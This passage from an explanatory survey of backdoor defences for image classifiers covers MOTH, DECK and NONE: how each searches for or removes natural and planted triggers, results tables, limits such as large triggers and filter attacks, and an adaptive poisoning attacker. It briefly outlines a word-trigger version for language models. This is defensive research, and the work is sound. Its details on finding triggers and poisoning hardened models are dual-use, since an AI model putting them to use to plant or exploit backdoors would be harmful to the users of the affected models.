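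Tao, Liu and colleagues also outline a version for language models, in which class distance would be the number of characters or words in the smallest trigger. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no choice of whether a word is in the sentence with a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, to make gradient search possible. The hardening would then insert the words this search finds into ordinary sentences and keep the correct labels. They left the experiments to future work.

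### DECK and triggers that cover the whole picture

A filter is only one way to change a whole picture, and writing a separate search for every kind of change would be slow, so DECK uses a more flexible trigger generator. Tao, Liu and colleagues used it to find a natural trigger in an ImageNet model that made the model classify 96% of the pictures of one kind of fish as birds. To a person, the changed pictures looked like the originals in slightly different colours.

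As with the feature-space triggers described earlier, the generator has a transformation layer between an encoder and a decoder. It also adjusts the average and spread of each colour channel before the image reaches the encoder. The search tunes these colour settings and the transformation layer until the classifier gives the target label, with penalties that keep the image recognisable. The same encoder and decoder work for every classifier.

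The transformation layer divides the feature map into regions and applies a different set of weights to each. A uniform change could not reproduce a filter such as Toaster, which colours the centre of a picture dark orange and the edges lighter. Encoders discard information as they shrink a picture. Common decoders fill the gaps with zeros or repeated values, which creates artificial patterns in the result, so the DECK decoder uses random values instead.

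DECK chooses pairs of classes in much the same way as MOTH and trains on the changed pictures with their correct labels. It measures class distance by how much the encoder's features change. The table shows average distances on this scale, which is unrelated to the scale for patches.

| Dataset and network | Normal training | MOTH | Adversarial training | DECK | Adversarial training and DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
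| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 22.62 | 25.92 | 32.28 | 34.60 | 39.18 |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 21.18 | 23.21 | 30.28 | 25.95 | 41.29 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 27.60 | 26.64 | 34.50 | 37.88 | 43.31 |
| SVHN, NiN | 23.43 | 23.37 | 45.99 | 37.55 | 67.60 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 36.40 | 27.48 | 47.54 | 87.20 | 56.54 |

DECK increased the distances of these normally trained networks by 63.89% on average and reduced accuracy by 1.44 points. Adversarial training also increased the distance in all of these networks and in the four others that Tao, Liu and colleagues tested. It therefore also helps against triggers that cover the whole picture, even though these changes can be far larger than its training bound. DECK gave larger distances than adversarial training in three of the five networks and reduced accuracy much less.

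DECK was also the most reliable method for removing planted backdoors of this kind. Across 50 models with six types of trigger, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.06% to 1.94%. In the 34 of these that were filter-poisoned models from TrojAI, DECK removed every backdoor and MOTH removed 28. Tao, Liu and colleagues also applied DECK to 14 clean TrojAI models that the best scanner had flagged, and the scanner then flagged none of them. As with MOTH, this test hardened only models known to be clean.

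### NONE and neurons that act linearly

MOTH and DECK repair a trained model, whereas NONE, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, changes the original training and does not search for triggers. It builds on the observation behind their toy case, where stamping a trigger moves every input onto the same plane.

They prove a general version of this. Suppose a trigger works on every input and the model has no other triggers. The inputs that activate the backdoor are then exactly the points x that satisfy

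Ax = b

where the diagonal matrix A contains the mask, and b contains the trigger's values wherever the mask is 1. Wang, Ding and colleagues call this region a hyperplane. Strictly speaking, it is one only if the trigger covers a single value. A trigger that covers 100 values fixes 100 coordinates, so the region is still flat but has 100 fewer dimensions than the input space.

The theorem's conditions are strict. Few natural triggers work on every input, and Sun, Agarwal and Kolter showed experimentally that even a poisoned model can have several different triggers. The theorem is therefore better seen as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

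The method looks in the network's neurons for the cause of such flat regions. Most image classifiers use a function called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The bend at zero lets a network form curved boundaries. But if a neuron's input is positive for nearly every picture, the neuron acts as a linear function. Wang, Ding and colleagues found that the neurons carrying the backdoor in a poisoned ResNet18 had mostly positive inputs only when the trigger was present.

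NONE repeats the following steps during training:

1. Train the model as usual and record the input of every neuron for every training picture.
2. Mark a neuron as compromised if its input is positive, or zero, for at least 95% of the pictures.
3. Split the values of each marked neuron into two groups, and take one of them as a reference for normal behaviour.
4. Remove training pictures whose values lie too far from the reference group, since they may be poisoned or unusually biased.
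5. Reset the marked neurons to fresh starting values and continue training.

NONE lowered the average success rate of planted backdoors from 93.34% to 1.91%, but its results for natural backdoors were much weaker. The table gives averages over six trigger sizes, from 2% to 12% of the picture.

| Dataset and network | Success rate, normal training | Success rate, NONE | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, NONE |
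|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 87.62% | 34.21% | 91.02% | 86.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 71.88% | 37.49% | 90.78% | 81.83% |
| TrojAI, VGG11 | 72.09% | 56.68% | 99.88% | 99.04% |
| TrojAI, ResNet18 | 54.33% | 34.98% | 99.91% | 98.13% |

The average success rate fell from about 71% to 41%, so natural triggers still worked on many pictures. This may be partly because a natural backdoor comes from features found throughout the training data. Removing a few unusual pictures does not remove those features, and the model can learn them again after NONE resets its neurons. With a planted backdoor, by contrast, NONE can find and discard nearly all the poisoned pictures.

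NONE also fails against large planted triggers. On CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixel images, the success rate after NONE was 1.07% for a 3 by 3 pixel trigger, 32.27% for 15 by 15, and 99.82% for 20 by 20. People can easily notice triggers that large. Wang, Ding and colleagues did not report error bars, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

These results are hard to compare with those for MOTH because Wang, Ding and colleagues measured how often a trigger of fixed size worked, while Tao, Liu and colleagues measured how large a trigger had to be to reach a fixed success rate. On natural backdoors, Wang, Ding and colleagues compared NONE only with a form of training that limits the influence of individual samples and adds noise. That method reduced accuracy much more than NONE did and in several cases made the triggers more successful.

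### Do the methods overfit to the trigger search?

Tao, Liu and colleagues say in their published code that MOTH's trigger search was inspired by Neural Cleanse, which they also use for measurement. This raises the concern that hardened models have only learned to resist that search.

The ABS measurement described earlier is evidence that MOTH did more than train models to mislead Neural Cleanse, but ABS also looks for patches. The removal of planted backdoors is stronger evidence because it is measured with the attacker's own trigger, not one found by a search. If MOTH had only trained models to mislead Neural Cleanse, the planted polygons should still have worked. However, this result only shows that the models stopped responding to particular triggers, and they may still respond to other small ones.

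The evidence that MOTH specialises in patches is much clearer. On the DECK scale, which measures changes to the whole picture, MOTH had no effect on average across the five networks in the table above. *DECK* also measured two of these networks with a third tool, which searches for simple colour filters.

| Network after MOTH | Change in distance, patches | Change, DECK triggers | Change, filters |
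|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | +108.62% | +14.04% | +9.58% |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | +190.40% | −23.90% | −69.47% |

The SVHN network gained more robustness to patches than any other normally trained network in the main comparison, but it became considerably easier to fool with a filter. Tao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the search finds triggers with very few pixels on SVHN, so the training teaches the network little about changes to the whole picture. That could explain why the network didn't improve against the filter, but not why it got worse.

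The earlier linear example may explain this, because its diffuse model withstood concentrated changes but not small changes to every feature. Training against patches rewards a model for spreading its evidence over many pixels, which may make it more vulnerable to changes that affect all of them at once.

On the DECK scale, adding MOTH to the two adversarially trained SVHN networks reduced their class distances by 14% and 17%, undoing part of the protection they already had. It increased the distances of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by 5% to 14%.

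The same objection applies to DECK, since it trains and measures with its own generator. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet20, it increased the distance by 52.66% when measured with that generator but by 20.42% when measured with filters. For the SVHN ResNet32, the two figures were similar, at 142.73% and 148.35%. Filters change the whole picture, so this comparison doesn't test patches, which usually still worked after the feature-space training described earlier.

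Nearly all of these tests come from the group that developed MOTH and DECK. That probably makes the unfavourable results for MOTH more credible, although they also helped show the need for DECK.

Tao, Liu and colleagues also tested DECK against an attacker who knows about it, poisons the training data and optimises the trigger while DECK is running. With 20% of the data poisoned, the trigger succeeded 60.43% of the time, and applying DECK again reduced this to 9.94%. With 50% poisoned, the success rate fell from 74.94% to 4.42%, but the poisoning had already cut the model's accuracy to 67.86%, which a user would notice. An attacker who relies on natural backdoors can instead search the hardened model for longer or try a kind of trigger that the training left out, and the filter results for the SVHN network show how effective this can be.
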